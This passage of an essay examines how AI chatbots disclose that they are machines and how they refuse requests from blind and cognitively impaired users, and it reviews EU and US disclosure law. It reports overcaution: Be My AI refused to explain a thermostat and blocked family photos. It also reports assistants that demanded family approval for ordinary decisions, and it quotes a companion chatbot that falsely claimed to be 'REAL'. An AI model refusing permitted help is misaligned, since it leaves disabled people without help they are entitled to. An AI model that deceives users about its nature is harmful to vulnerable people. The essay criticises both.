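A chatbot can also mention its limits in its replies, without a separate notice. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, measured how often chatbots do this in conversations about suicide. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, and every chatbot recommended outside help, such as a crisis line. The user then refused with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you," up to ten times or until the chatbot stopped recommending outside help.

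After a refusal, chatbots acknowledged a limit in 35.5% of replies on average. A few models with high rates raise that average. The median rate was 24.4%, and the rate for ChatGPT's default model was 19.8%. The table shows the five pairs of older and newer versions, which include both the highest and lowest rates in the study.

| Model line | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash (3.7, 3.8) | 90.2% | 93.9% |
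| GPT Luna (5.6, 6) | 40.4% | 21.6% |
| GPT Sol (5.6, 6) | 26.4% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet (5, 5.5) | 24.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Opus (5, 5.5) | 13.0% | 1.3% |

The coding scheme distinguished seven main kinds of limit that a chatbot might acknowledge: that it is not human, is not a trained professional, cannot be present, cannot check on the user later, cannot summon help, cannot feel what the user feels, or cannot replace a person. The published results combine them all, so they do not show how often a chatbot states the limits that matter most to someone like Bue.

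The percentages also depend on which AI model codes the replies. On a sample of 200 replies, the study's coder found an acknowledged limit in 12.5%, while other models found one in between 3.8% and 14.0%. The models ranked the chatbots in almost the same order, so the differences between chatbots are more trustworthy than the exact rates. But the figures also cover different stretches of conversation. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, so its 1.3% represents about two of roughly 150 replies. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it and produced nearly 1,500 replies.

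The users in the study were scripts, so no disabled people took part. The chatbots also ran without the extra instructions that companies add to their apps. The study therefore shows what the models tend to write in a crisis, but not what a cognitively impaired person would understand.

After the first refusal, Claude Opus 5 answered, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." Most people would take this as a figure of speech, but someone with dementia could take it to mean that a person is nearby and will stay. "You can keep typing to me. I am a computer program, so I cannot come to you" is almost as warm and harder to misread. In a crisis, the chatbot should also say where to find human help.

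### Four ways to disclose

The comparison below draws on the evidence above and on how screen readers work. None of these studies tested the four methods against each other.

| Method | A blind user | A user with memory loss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed banner | Hears it only if she moves to it | Can reread it, if he notices it and knows what "AI" means | People stop noticing it |
| Spoken opening | Hears it before the first reply | May understand it, then forget it | It is over long before it matters |
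| Timed reminders | Hears them if the developer codes them to be announced | Regains the fact for a few minutes | The clock ignores what is happening in the chat, and the message may distress him |
| Truthful answer when asked | Hears it like any other reply | Gets it at the moment he is wondering | It depends on him asking and on the chatbot recognising the question |

Every product should at least answer truthfully when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. This adds no listening time, and the objections to unrequested reminders don't apply to someone who has just asked. It also doesn't require guessing who has a disability. A truthful answer would have given Bue the fact he was asking for.

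Answering truthfully when a user asks isn't enough alone, because a person who is convinced that the chatbot Billie is real has no reason to ask. A spoken or written disclosure covers the start of the conversation, and "AI chatbot" in the label of every message covers the rest without interrupting anyone. A banner adds little for a blind user but is useful to a sighted one if it stays in view. "You are chatting with a computer. Billie is not a real person" is better than "AI", and should replace any mark that suggests a verified human. I would make timed reminders a setting that the user can turn on, perhaps with help from someone they trust, and have the chatbot give unrequested reminders only when the conversation turns to meeting in person, money or medicine. The company must still provide timed reminders where the law requires them.

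The chatbot should also recognise when a user asks indirectly whether it is a machine. Bue wrote "are you kidding me" and asked where Billie lived. Either message could prompt the same reply: "I am a computer program. I have no body and no home, so we cannot meet." The chatbot must give this reply even if it has instructions to stay in character. People who enjoy role play would lose a little of the illusion, but they could resume the story afterwards.

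After a chatbot answers that it is a program, its later messages must not contradict that answer. If it then writes, "Should I expect a kiss when you arrive?", a man with a failing memory may remember only the invitation.

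## Refusals, restrictions and the user's right to decide

Bue's family would have been grateful if the chatbot had refused to give him an address. But many refusals withhold something harmless or useful, and disabled people often have fewer other ways to get it.

A man commenting on AppleVis' *Introducing Be My Eyes' Virtual Volunteer* (2023), a podcast for blind Apple users, described a recent stay in a freezing hotel room. His sighted guide had retired for the evening, and he could not find any controls on the thermostat by touch. He photographed it with Be My AI and asked how to make the room warmer. The app replied that a safety constraint prevented it from telling him. He then called a human volunteer, and the thermostat turned out to have raised buttons shaped like up and down arrows.

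A sighted guest who got the same refusal would have looked at the thermostat and pressed an arrow. The blind guest needed a sighted person to help him, and without the volunteer he might have spent the night in the cold.

For some pictures, the AI is the only source of a description. Seven participants in *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance* (2024) valued Be My AI's descriptions of social media images that had no alt text. One also said that sighted people now send pictures without feeling they have to describe them perfectly. That makes friendships easier, but it may leave the user with no description if the app refuses.

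Many users get past an unnecessary refusal by rephrasing the question, but people with cognitive impairments may find this harder and lose access to the answer. Someone with aphasia may have spent several minutes writing the first version, and someone with memory loss may not remember what they asked.

### Describing people's faces

Be My Eyes, which connects blind people with sighted volunteers, began testing Be My AI in March 2023. The app used GPT-4V, OpenAI's model for answering questions about images. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the test grew from nearly 200 blind and low-vision people to 16,000 by September. Testers repeatedly asked the app to describe faces, including their own and those of people they met and people on social media.

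OpenAI had trained the model to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify a person in a photo. The company also added refusals for most questions about sensitive traits such as race, and for questions a photo cannot answer, such as what job a woman has. It cited privacy, the law and bias. People in a photo may not have agreed to let a company analyse their faces, and earlier facial recognition systems had worked less well for some races than for others.

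These limits affected simple descriptions too. Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester, found that the app had stopped describing faces to him because it had obscured them for privacy. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces* reports that he felt he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

In early September 2023 the descriptions came back for a few days, and then the app began blocking whole pictures. One man on AppleVis had heard a description of his nephew smiling with a dog in his arms. When he tried the same photo again, the app described it as a placeholder for an image with possibly sensitive content. He got the same message for a birthday card from his grandmother.

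In its statement *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (18 September 2023), Be My Eyes called the privacy concerns legitimate but sided with users who wanted faces described. It distinguished describing a face from identifying the person, and said that without descriptions blind people struggled to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. The app was describing faces again the next morning, according to David Redmond, who wrote about the dispute for an Irish sight-loss charity.

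Redmond had some sympathy for the privacy case, because the app had once given him a person's name unprompted. He drew a comparison with the rule that taxi drivers cannot turn away guide dogs, but left open whether blind people's right to descriptions should similarly override a bystander's objection. The comparison works best when the company soon deletes the data behind the description, because a guide dog is in the taxi only for the ride, while a company could keep a stranger's face on file for years.

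Equal access is a strong argument for describing faces but a weak one for naming strangers. Sighted people can see that a stranger has grey hair and is frowning, but they can't learn the stranger's name by looking. They do recognise their friends, however, and an app could give blind people much of the same ability by letting them save the faces of friends who agree to it, without identifying everyone in the street.

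Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI* tells users that the app can describe pictures with faces but cannot identify anyone. Descriptions of faces are unavailable in Illinois, where a state law restricts the use of biometric data and lawsuits have cost companies hundreds of millions of dollars. Be My Eyes believes its descriptions are legal there but does not want to put the whole service at risk. The help page probably dates from about 2023, since it describes the 2008 law as 15 years old, so the Illinois restriction may have changed.

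Google has chosen a stricter design for its smart glasses. In *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear*, Izadi (2026) announced face redaction as one of the privacy features. *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the glasses are meant to remove bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the image. Google Play also bans apps that use the camera to identify faces in real time. If the redaction works as intended, Gemini presumably could not tell a blind wearer whether the person opposite is smiling. The protection also has a gap for blind bystanders, because the glasses signal recording with a light.

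By contrast, Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* describes an internal Meta plan for "Name Tag", a feature that would identify people and give the wearer information about them. Meta planned to release it at a conference for the blind before offering it to the public. Tech Policy Press' *For Meta's smart glasses, access is an afterthought* accused the company of using disability rights as a "Trojan horse". Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy* cites a June 2026 Wired report that the code was already in Meta's app, although users could not switch it on. Meta has since removed it, according to Techwalla's *Meta Smart Glasses for Blind People Face Serious Privacy Tradeoffs*. The feature would have helped blind people, but that doesn't justify giving it to everyone else.

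Even permitted descriptions can be wrong. In *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), one participant enjoyed learning from Be My AI that a friend was East Asian, but eight had problems with how it described people, particularly their gender and age, and sometimes it said only "a person". An app can avoid some of these errors by describing visible features, such as a beard or long hair, and letting the user draw the conclusion.

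Some blind people also want an opinion on their own appearance. The Financial Express reports that at least four apps specialise in this and can rate a user's looks against traditional beauty standards. One woman who had lost her sight said it was the closest she would get to a mirror, and asked for a score out of 10. There is little research on how these ratings affect people. An app could reasonably decline to give a score and still describe her face in detail.

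### Sexual, violent and unreadable pictures

The man with the photo of his nephew had earlier asked Be My AI for more detail about a photo of his wife in a bikini. The app replied that it wanted to protect the privacy of the person in the photo. His wife, who was listening, laughed and asked why she would pose on a beach if she wanted privacy.

Blind users disagreed about such refusals. Some said the company was treating them like children, since sighted adults can look at any picture they own. Others were grateful for a free app and feared that one news story about a child using it to look at a magazine could lead to much tighter restrictions. Several wanted each user to be able to turn adult content on or off.

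A filter can block a vivid description of a picture and still tell the user what kind of picture it is. *Aegis2.0* (2025) presents a safety dataset and a set of rules for AI filters. The rules bar explicit descriptions of sexual or violent images but allow general information and warnings about them. Under these rules, an app could say, "This picture shows a naked man. I don't describe sexual images in detail." Someone who has received the picture from a stranger then knows enough to delete it and block the sender. The rules also bar any sexual description of a child, and a setting that lets adults turn on explicit descriptions should not change that.

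For violent news photos, the app could start with a warning such as "This photo shows people with serious injuries" and ask whether the user wants more detail. A sighted reader can look away from a shocking photo, but a listener may hear the worst part before they can stop the speech.

An AI model is usually right to decline to guess when a photo is unreadable, because models make far more mistakes with poor photos. One early tester of Be My AI complained that it had very confidently told them about a menu item that didn't exist. According to its help page, the app asks for another picture if it can't get the information from the first. In poor light, it may also suggest calling a volunteer.

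The app has to make clear whether another photo would help. "I can't help with this image" could mean that the picture is too dark or that a rule forbids the description. A blind user who thinks the picture is too dark may keep photographing something the app will never describe, while one who thinks a rule forbids the description may give up when turning on a lamp would have been enough.

Be My Eyes also tells people not to use the app for medicines or for sensitive personal and financial information. For personal and financial information, it recommends asking a trusted friend or relative, who then sees the information. Stony Brook University's *Can AI Assistants Protect the Privacy of Blind and Low-Vision Users?* describes FiG-Priv, a system that masks only the risky parts of an image. In one example, it let an AI describe a financial report without revealing the names and amounts. This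 helps someone sort their post but doesn't let them find out the amount.

### What a usable refusal contains

The "placeholder" message shows how confusing a refusal can be. A filter had apparently replaced the photo before the AI model received it, and the model described the replacement as if the user had sent it. People on AppleVis wondered whether this was a bug, a new rule about faces or the first step towards charging for the app.

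A usable refusal has four parts.

- **That it is a refusal.** The first words should make this clear, because a screen reader user may not listen to the end. If the app describes a family photo but leaves out the faces, it should mention that too.
- **The reason.** "I don't" suits a rule and "I can't" suits a lack of ability or a bad photo. A short true reason is enough.
- **What the AI can still do.** It might describe a person without naming them, or read the rest of a letter.
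- **Where else to turn.** This should be something the user can do now, preferably with a button right after the message.

The examples below are invented.

| Request | Vague refusal | Usable refusal |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I make it warmer?" | "I can't assist due to safety guidelines." | "I don't give instructions for this device, for safety reasons. I can describe it: there are two raised arrows on the right. You can also call a volunteer." |
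| "Who is this woman?" | "I'm unable to process this image." | "I don't name people from their faces, to protect their privacy. She has short grey hair and is smiling. A friend may know her name." |
| "What does this letter say?" | "Please try again." | "I can't read this letter because the photo is too dark. Turn on a light and take another, or call a volunteer." |

In the first example, describing the buttons solves the problem, which suggests the rule was too broad. Writing out what the AI can still do is therefore a good way to test a rule before release.

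OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that people need a clear public framework for how AI should behave. Publishing the rules lets researchers and disability organisations challenge them, but a user who is refused help needs the reason in the refusal itself.

For someone with a cognitive impairment, the message could keep only the refusal and one next step, with the rest behind a "Why?" button.

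### Restrictions meant for people with cognitive impairment

Some AI developers add restrictions to their products because they expect users to have trouble judging an answer. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how these restrictions affect older people with cognitive impairment. Of the 45 people in the study, 22 had mild impairment, 12 moderate and 11 severe. The researchers interviewed 31 directly and relied on caregivers (relatives and doctors) to represent the other 14.

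Participants came from community health centres and hospitals, and interviews lasted 35 to 55 minutes. About half the participants used assistants that answer medical questions, 28 used health management apps, 15 used memory or thinking exercises, and 12 used chatbots for companionship. Only two of the 31 people interviewed directly had studied beyond junior high school.

From the interviews, the researchers identified five mechanisms, or ways in which the products shaped what people could do.

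| Mechanism | What the product does | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability constraint | Limits its topics, hedges or declines risky requests | A man who asked about dizziness heard that it had many possible causes and that he should contact a doctor |
| Human oversight embedding | Involves a relative or clinician before the user can act | A man could not change the time of a reminder without a second person's face scan |
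| Cognitive engagement maintenance | Asks questions or gives hints before answering | An app helped a man remember where his medicine was by asking about a drawer |
| Human–AI relationship regulation | Interrupts long chats and suggests other activities or people | A man who liked chatting with AI joked that the robot pushed him away |
| Risk transparency and control | Discloses recording and risks, and offers settings to manage them | A man who learned that the app was recording him held back some of what he wanted to say |

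The third mechanism helps people think for themselves, while the other four mainly reduce risk by limiting what the AI does or giving someone else a say.

Some participants valued the caution. The man with dizziness trusted the system more because it did not give a definite cause. A doctor was pleased when an AI expressed uncertainty, because she worried that her patients would pick up false information.

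But almost all participants with mild impairment and many with moderate impairment also ran into problems. The man who had trusted the answer about dizziness resented having to consult his family about things he could decide himself. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he said. Another man complained that the AI always told him to ask a doctor when he only wanted a general idea. Both reactions make sense, because a question about breakfast doesn't call for a doctor the way a worrying symptom does.

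Restrictions can also add to the mental effort they are supposed to reduce. One woman said that tasks she could once complete alone now took many steps and involved other people, and that the accessibility features had become "big barriers". The man who needed a second face scan said the constant questions tired him until he no longer wanted to use the app.

One 68-year-old woman saw a warning not to handle an issue herself and to contact her family. She stopped, although she didn't fully understand the warning. She had no way to tell whether it had prevented a mistake or frightened her out of doing something harmless. If the company measured only whether people stopped, it would count this as a success.

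### Why fewer complaints don't show success

The accounts of people with severe impairment contained few complaints. Meng and colleagues give several possible explanations other than that the restrictions suit these users. They used AI less often and for simpler purposes, such as hearing a reminder, and caregivers chose the options and pressed the buttons for them. Some may have adapted to the restrictions, and others may have been unable to recognise or express a problem.

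One caregiver said of a woman with severe impairment, "She just does whatever she's told." Her obedience shows that the product is easy for the caregiver to manage, but not whether she wanted something else. A man with moderate impairment explained that restricted information would once have made him angry, but was "just right for me" now that he could feel his thinking slow down. His comment is good evidence that a user can come to welcome limits, and we have it only because someone asked him.

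The researchers could not question the 11 people with severe impairment directly, because caregivers represented all of them. They also deliberately removed or reworded caregivers' claims about what people felt. This was careful, but the study would therefore contain little evidence of frustration in this group even if all 11 were frustrated.

A company that tracks complaints could make the same mistake. Suppose a product has 40 users with mild impairment, 75% of whom complain, and 60 with severe impairment, 5% of whom complain. That makes 33 complaints. If 20 of the mild group develop severe impairment over the next few years, the same rates produce 19 complaints, a fall of 42%, although the product has not improved.

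The study has other limits. It compared people at different stages at one point in time and did not follow anyone as their condition progressed. Participants had to recall past use, which is difficult for people with memory problems, and the researchers had no logs to check their accounts against. Family involvement in care varies between cultures, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

The interview questions may have influenced the five categories too. The list of prompts already included repeated questions, refusals, confirmation requests and reminders of risk. The researchers say they developed the categories from the answers and not from this list, but people are more likely to mention what an interviewer asks about. Most importantly for the argument about safety, the study did not measure harm, so it shows how restrictions affected people's sense of control but not how many bad decisions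 the restrictions prevented.

### Dignity of risk and the case for protection

"Dignity of risk" is the idea that treating people as adults includes letting them make choices that might go wrong. Meng and colleagues cite a 2020 article by Tanis and Lewis, who argue that people with cognitive disabilities should be able to take reasonable risks rather than be shielded from all risk. Nondisabled people can ignore a doctor's advice or buy something foolish without their family's permission. Losing that freedom is also a harm, though incident reports rarely include it.

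The protective view starts from the fact that some people cannot judge a fluent but false answer or foresee the consequences of acting on it. One doctor in the study preferred human oversight because doctors, at least, are accountable for their decisions. Bue's death shows that the danger is real, and that people sometimes want to go ahead because they have been deceived.

In supported decision-making, a supporter explains the options, checks that the person has understood and helps them express a choice, but the person decides. One man in the study handed his phone to his daughter because the AI had told him not to decide alone. She read the message and told him what to do. With supported decision-making, she would have explained the message and asked what he wanted. An AI can help by laying out two options in simple words, and it should address him as well as his daughter.

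This approach takes time, the supporter can steer the answer, and some people cannot understand a particular choice even with good help. The case for letting someone else decide is strongest when the person cannot understand the choice even with help and the possible harm is serious and hard to undo. Even then, it applies only to that decision, not to everything the person does with the app.

The strength of a restriction should therefore depend on the action as well as the person. Moving a lunch reminder needs only an undo button. Before moving a medicine reminder, the app can say, "You take this tablet with breakfast. Move it to 11?" A one-day delay on a large payment to a stranger might protect the person almost as well as a family veto, because it gives them time to talk to someone, and it leaves the decision with them.

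### Who should control the settings

A product can let the user choose its restrictions, let a caregiver set them, or infer the user's needs from their behaviour. No study described here compares the three, so the table is based on reasoning.

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main risk | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Respects their wishes | They may not find the setting, or may forget it | Little, if its name describes what it does |
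| A caregiver | Helps people who cannot manage settings | The caregiver may restrict too much, or misuse the control | The user's activity to the caregiver, and their need for care to the company |
| The system | Needs no set-up and can respond to tiredness | It may guess wrong, and the user may not know why the product changed | A guess about the user's health that they never agreed to share |

User-chosen settings should be the default. Their names should describe what they do, because "Short answers" reveals much less about the user than "Dementia mode" to the company or to anyone looking at the screen. They should also be available to everyone, so that turning one on doesn't mark a person as disabled.

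Caregiver control is sometimes necessary, but in Meng and colleagues' study, caregivers emphasised controlling risk, while users with mild impairment cared more about their own judgement. One woman's son decided which of her settings could be on. A relative who approves payments may also be the person taking the user's money. The user should be able to see who controls what, and caregivers should not get access to the user's private conversations just because they manage the reminders.

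People with progressive conditions could make some of these choices early. A woman with mild dementia might decide that her daughter will later be allowed to approve large payments but never to read her chats. Meng and colleagues similarly recommend letting users help decide when oversight applies, and asking for their views while they can still express objections. The app should ask her again from time to time, since she may change her mind.

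They also suggest that a system could adjust its support based on signs such as slow replies, changes in how someone uses the product, and expressions of frustration. This could spare a tired person ten more questions. But a blind user who listens to a 150-word answer at 300 words a minute needs 30 seconds to hear it before replying. The system might treat this delay as a sign of confusion and start asking for family approval.

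Even a fairly accurate detector would often flag the wrong people. Suppose 200 of a chatbot's 10,000 users have a cognitive impairment, and the detector identifies 80% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 160 people correctly and 490 incorrectly, so about three in four of those flagged have no impairment. The company would also hold 650 guesses about people's health, which could interest advertisers, insurers and scammers.

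Face descriptions raise the same privacy problem. If glasses described faces only to blind wearers, the company would have to know who was blind. It could ask for medical proof, which many people would not want to give, or accept the user's word, which would let sighted people claim to be blind. The company can avoid this problem by offering descriptions to all users and restricting the naming of strangers for all of them.

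A system can still offer a change based on the user's behaviour. After several slow replies from the user, it could ask, "Would you like shorter answers?" If the user says no, it should carry on as before and keep no record of why it asked.

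## What the law requires of accessible disclosures

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required AI products to include an accessible disclosure that they are AI. American and Chinese rules require similar disclosures but leave accessibility to separate laws.

The EU rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act. Most of the duties fall on providers, who develop AI systems and offer them under their own names, or on deployers, who use AI systems professionally.

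| Paragraph | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider | Make sure people know they are interacting with an AI |
| 2 | Provider | Put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, sound and video |
| 3 | Deployer | Tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits |
| 4 | Deployer | Disclose deepfakes, and AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed |

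Paragraph 5 requires this information to be clear and distinguishable, and to reach people no later than their first contact with the system or the content. It ends, "The information shall conform to the applicable accessibility requirements." AccessiWay's *AI Act Article 50 is live* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells accessibility services, claims that almost all compliance checklists omit this last requirement.

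Article 50 covers only identity disclosures and content labels, two of the five kinds of notice. It does not require a chatbot to explain a refusal, warn about a danger or disclose that it can make mistakes, although other laws may.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain how authorities should apply the article. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

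### Whose understanding counts

A provider can leave out the identity disclosure if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would find it obvious that they were dealing with an AI. This test can account for disability because the Commission bases the hypothetical person on the product's likely audience. If that audience includes disabled or elderly people, the provider has to expect its average member to know and notice less. If the general public can use the product and vulnerable users are less likely to realize that it is an AI, the provider cannot rely on the exception.

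A coding assistant available only to professional developers needs no disclosure, but the maker of a lifelike AI robot pet must provide one, even to a care home resident who believes the pet is alive. This duty applies to the maker and doesn't settle whether staff may go along with the resident's belief.

Providers can choose the form of the disclosure, but the Commission considers each of these insufficient alone:

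- a statement in the terms and conditions
- a watermark or metadata that people cannot perceive
- a vague word such as "assistant"
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI"
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs"
- a tone or earcon, although it may help visually impaired users recognise the AI

A bank's chatbot that opens with "I am a virtual assistant" should therefore probably add that it is an AI. The Commission also suggests putting written disclosures near the input or output field, or in an opening greeting. The greeting is safer for screen reader users.

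One prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. But the European Commission expects periodic reminders to be needed in riskier contexts, such as companion chatbots, health or financial advice, and systems that interact with vulnerable people. Its list of vulnerable people includes anyone with a disability. Almost every public chatbot has some disabled users, so reading the list literally would require reminders nearly everywhere, which contradicts the rule that one notice is usually enough. Under the Commission's guidelines, disclosures should also be proportionate, which suggests that the risk of the conversation should matter more than the presence of disabled users. Whether reminders help at all is disputed, as the debate about companion chatbots showed.

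The guidelines are firmer about direct questions and confusion. Providers must design a system to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks about its nature or seems confused about it. Bue asked Billie about its nature and seemed confused about it. In the EU today, Billie's answer, "I'm REAL", would clearly conflict with this guidance.

AI agents must identify themselves to the people they contact and say whom they are acting for. At key steps, such as asking for authorisation or reporting a result, they should also remind the person instructing them that they are AI.

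### Which AI products have to be accessible

The Commission says Article 50 "does not impose distinct or additional accessibility requirements". The "applicable" requirements come mainly from two older directives. The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since 28 June 2025, covers a fixed list of consumer products and services. The Web Accessibility Directive covers the websites and apps of public bodies.

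The table applies the directives' definitions to some typical AI products. A court could decide the doubtful cases either way.

| AI product | Directive that covers it |
|---|---|
| Chatbot on a tax office's website | Web Accessibility Directive |
| Support chat in a bank's app for consumers | European Accessibility Act, as part of a banking service |
| Shopping assistant on an online shop's website | European Accessibility Act, as part of e-commerce |
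| Assistant built into a new phone's operating system | European Accessibility Act, as part of a consumer product |
| General chatbot with a paid subscription | Doubtful: selling the subscription is e-commerce, but the chat itself may not be |
| Companion chatbot inside a messaging app | Doubtful: the Act covers messaging between people |
| Free app that describes photos | Probably neither |
| AI tool that a private company uses only for its staff | Neither |

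The European Accessibility Act exempts even the listed services if the provider has fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. Larger companies can avoid a particular requirement if they show that meeting it would be a disproportionate burden.

The AI Act sets its own accessibility duty only for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Noori (2025) criticises this limit in a guide for the European Disability Forum, which represents disabled people's organisations across Europe. Many of the AI tools disabled people use, including image describers, speech generators and personal assistants, fall outside the high-risk category. Noori argues that a tool with low or medium risk for most people can be high-risk for a disabled person. The earlier cheese example supports this, since a sighted person is unlikely to need an app to check for mould.

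Article 50's clarity requirement fills part of the gap. The Commission considers information clear only if the people concerned, including disabled people, can notice, access and easily understand it. Information that people can easily overlook, such as a notice under several layers of menus, does not count as clear. On this reading, a photo app would break Article 50 if its identity disclosure were missing from the accessibility tree, even if neither directive covered the app.

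A company could object that paragraph 5 lists clarity and accessibility separately. If "clear" already meant accessible to everyone, there would be little point in limiting the accessibility condition to "applicable" requirements. One answer is that clarity requires people to actually receive the message, while the directives set detailed requirements for how a whole product works. I find that answer persuasive, but it rests on guidelines that a court need not follow.

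Even if the court agreed, the clarity requirement would cover only the disclosure, so an app could clearly announce that it is an AI and still have a Send button with no label for screen readers.

The requirement for clarity may help people with cognitive impairments more than the directives do. Companies commonly show that their websites comply by following a European standard, EN 301 549, which includes WCAG criteria only up to level AA and so omits the one on reading level. The Commission goes further and expects the information to be easy to understand for disabled people in the foreseeable audience. It recommends plain language and simplified wording but sets no test that a notice must pass.

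Under the guidelines, the duty to add machine-readable marks does not cover short AI outputs such as captions and alt text. A website can therefore publish an AI's description of a photo without a mark, and a blind reader may never learn that no person checked it.

### Accessible labels in the Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues), published on 10 June 2026, turns the duties on marks and labels into detailed steps. The code is voluntary. According to the European Commission, companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance, while others have to show that their own methods are adequate.

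The first section is for providers and concerns machine-readable marks and tools for detecting them. The second is for deployers and concerns labels on deepfakes and published text. It commits signatories to making labels accessible by means that include:

- audio descriptions or other cues that replace a visual label
- vibration for audio-only content, such as an alert before a deepfake recording starts, for people with hearing impairments
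- high-contrast icons that work with screen readers and for people with colour vision deficiencies
- labels that assistive technologies can detect

These measures are more specific than anything in Article 50, but signatories promise them "in accordance with applicable Union law", so the gap between the two directives also exists in the code. Signatories do, however, have to take account of vulnerable groups in their audience.

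The rules on placement should help everyone. People have to be able to recognise a label immediately, without pressing anything or paying sustained attention. A label therefore cannot appear only in a three-dot menu or a collapsed description, where earlier research found some platforms' labels. As an exception, labels for evidently artistic or satirical works may appear in the credits or an accompanying description.

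Under the code, labels should preferably be embedded in the picture or video itself. Screen readers cannot read these labels, so the deployer should add the same words as text on the page. A spoken label on a deepfake video can accompany the visual one but not replace it.

For audio-only deepfakes, signatories commit to a short spoken disclaimer at the start, in simple language. The code allows the disclaimer to be in either the language of the recording or English, so a Polish listener with dementia might not understand an English disclaimer before a Polish recording. Where appropriate, signatories repeat the disclaimer at intervals, and at least after interruptions such as advertisements.

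Until there is a common EU sound, signatories can use an earcon instead of the spoken disclaimer, but only if they teach people what the earcon means, for example through a public information campaign. The Commission's guidelines are stricter about chatbots and other interactive systems, for which an earcon alone is never enough. The stricter rule seems better for people with memory loss, who may forget what the sound means. A blind listener who knows the sound might prefer it to a spoken disclaimer before every clip.

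The first section gives people another way to find out where content came from. Providers who sign it must offer a detection tool, normally free of charge, that checks a file for their marks. The tool's results must be easy to understand and, where EU accessibility law applies, accessible to disabled people. The tool could help someone who suspects a recording is fake, but not someone who has no reason to check.

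### The EU icon and its tests

The code includes a free, optional icon in three versions. One adds "GENERATED" to "AI", another adds "MODIFIED", and the third has only "AI", so the deployer can add other text or an interactive layer with more details.

The AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, had the designs tested with users in several EU countries. The tests covered whether people noticed, understood and trusted the icon, and how it affected their view of the content's authenticity. All the designs were easy to notice, but those with a word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clear. Bontcheva and colleagues therefore included the two versions with words.

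The published account of the AI Office's icon test does not mention any disabled participants, and its summary gives no sample size or scores. The AI Office may have included disabled people without reporting it, but the account gives no evidence that the icon works for them. A test of how quickly sighted people notice an icon also cannot show what a screen reader announces.

The result fits earlier evidence that short, familiar words matter. The word "generated" helps people who know what AI is, but "A computer made this picture" would probably be easier for someone with an intellectual disability. Deployers can use their own label, but under the code, its main visual element should still be the letters "AI".

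Where national language law does not allow English, the acronym can be in the national language. The Slovenian regulator AKOS offers a set of icons in Slovenian. An audio-only EU icon is planned, but the code gives no date for it.

### Who has signed

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the first section of the code and 219 the second, according to the European Commission (2026). There were 266 signatories in all, so 56 had signed both.

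Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are listed as signatories of the first section but not of the second, which contains the detailed accessibility measures for labels. The second section's signatories include Lufthansa, Getty Images, Lenovo and many small media and advertising companies.

The second section of the code concerns organisations that publish deepfakes or certain AI-written texts. The AI companies mainly supply the tools, so their lack of commitment to that section doesn't mean they refused to make labels accessible. They must still follow Article 50 when they publish such content themselves, but their signatures on the code do not commit them to vibration alerts, audio descriptions or labels that screen readers can detect.

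Neither section covers identity disclosures, so a companion chatbot's provider could sign the whole code without promising anything about how it tells blind users that the companion is a machine. Only Article 50 and the guidelines apply to those disclosures.

### Companion chatbots and disability law in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 50. California and New York each passed a law on companion chatbots in 2025. The table gives the main rules as enacted.

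| | California, Senate Bill 243 | New York, General Business Law, Article 47 |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| First disclosure | Required if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human | Required at the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day |
| Reminders | At least every three hours, for users the operator knows are minors | At least every three hours of continued interaction, for all users |
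| Form | Clear and conspicuous | Spoken or written |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

California's test could fail to protect adults with cognitive impairments. A company might argue that a reasonable person would recognise its chatbot as a machine, and so leave out the disclosure even if someone with dementia would be misled. This argument is much harder to make in the EU when the chatbot's audience includes such users.

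New York avoids the problem by requiring the disclosure for everyone. But a company can give it in writing, and the law does not require the company to make sure screen readers announce it. A line of grey text that appears every three hours might satisfy the wording even if a blind user never hears it. Neither law was in force at the time of Bue's chats in March 2025.

Disability law determines whether these disclosures must be accessible. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires state and local governments and many businesses to communicate effectively with disabled people. A 2024 federal rule sets WCAG 2.1 at level AA as the standard for state and local governments' websites and apps, with later deadlines for smaller governments. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act sets accessibility standards for federal agencies' technology.

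Private AI companies face more uncertainty. The ADA has no detailed technical standard for business websites, and federal courts disagree about whether it covers a business that exists only online. A blind customer therefore has a stronger case against a supermarket with an inaccessible chatbot than against a companion app with no physical premises. EU law has a similar gap for companion apps, but their users can at least argue that an inaccessible disclosure fails Article 50's clarity requirement.

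### China's visible and spoken labels

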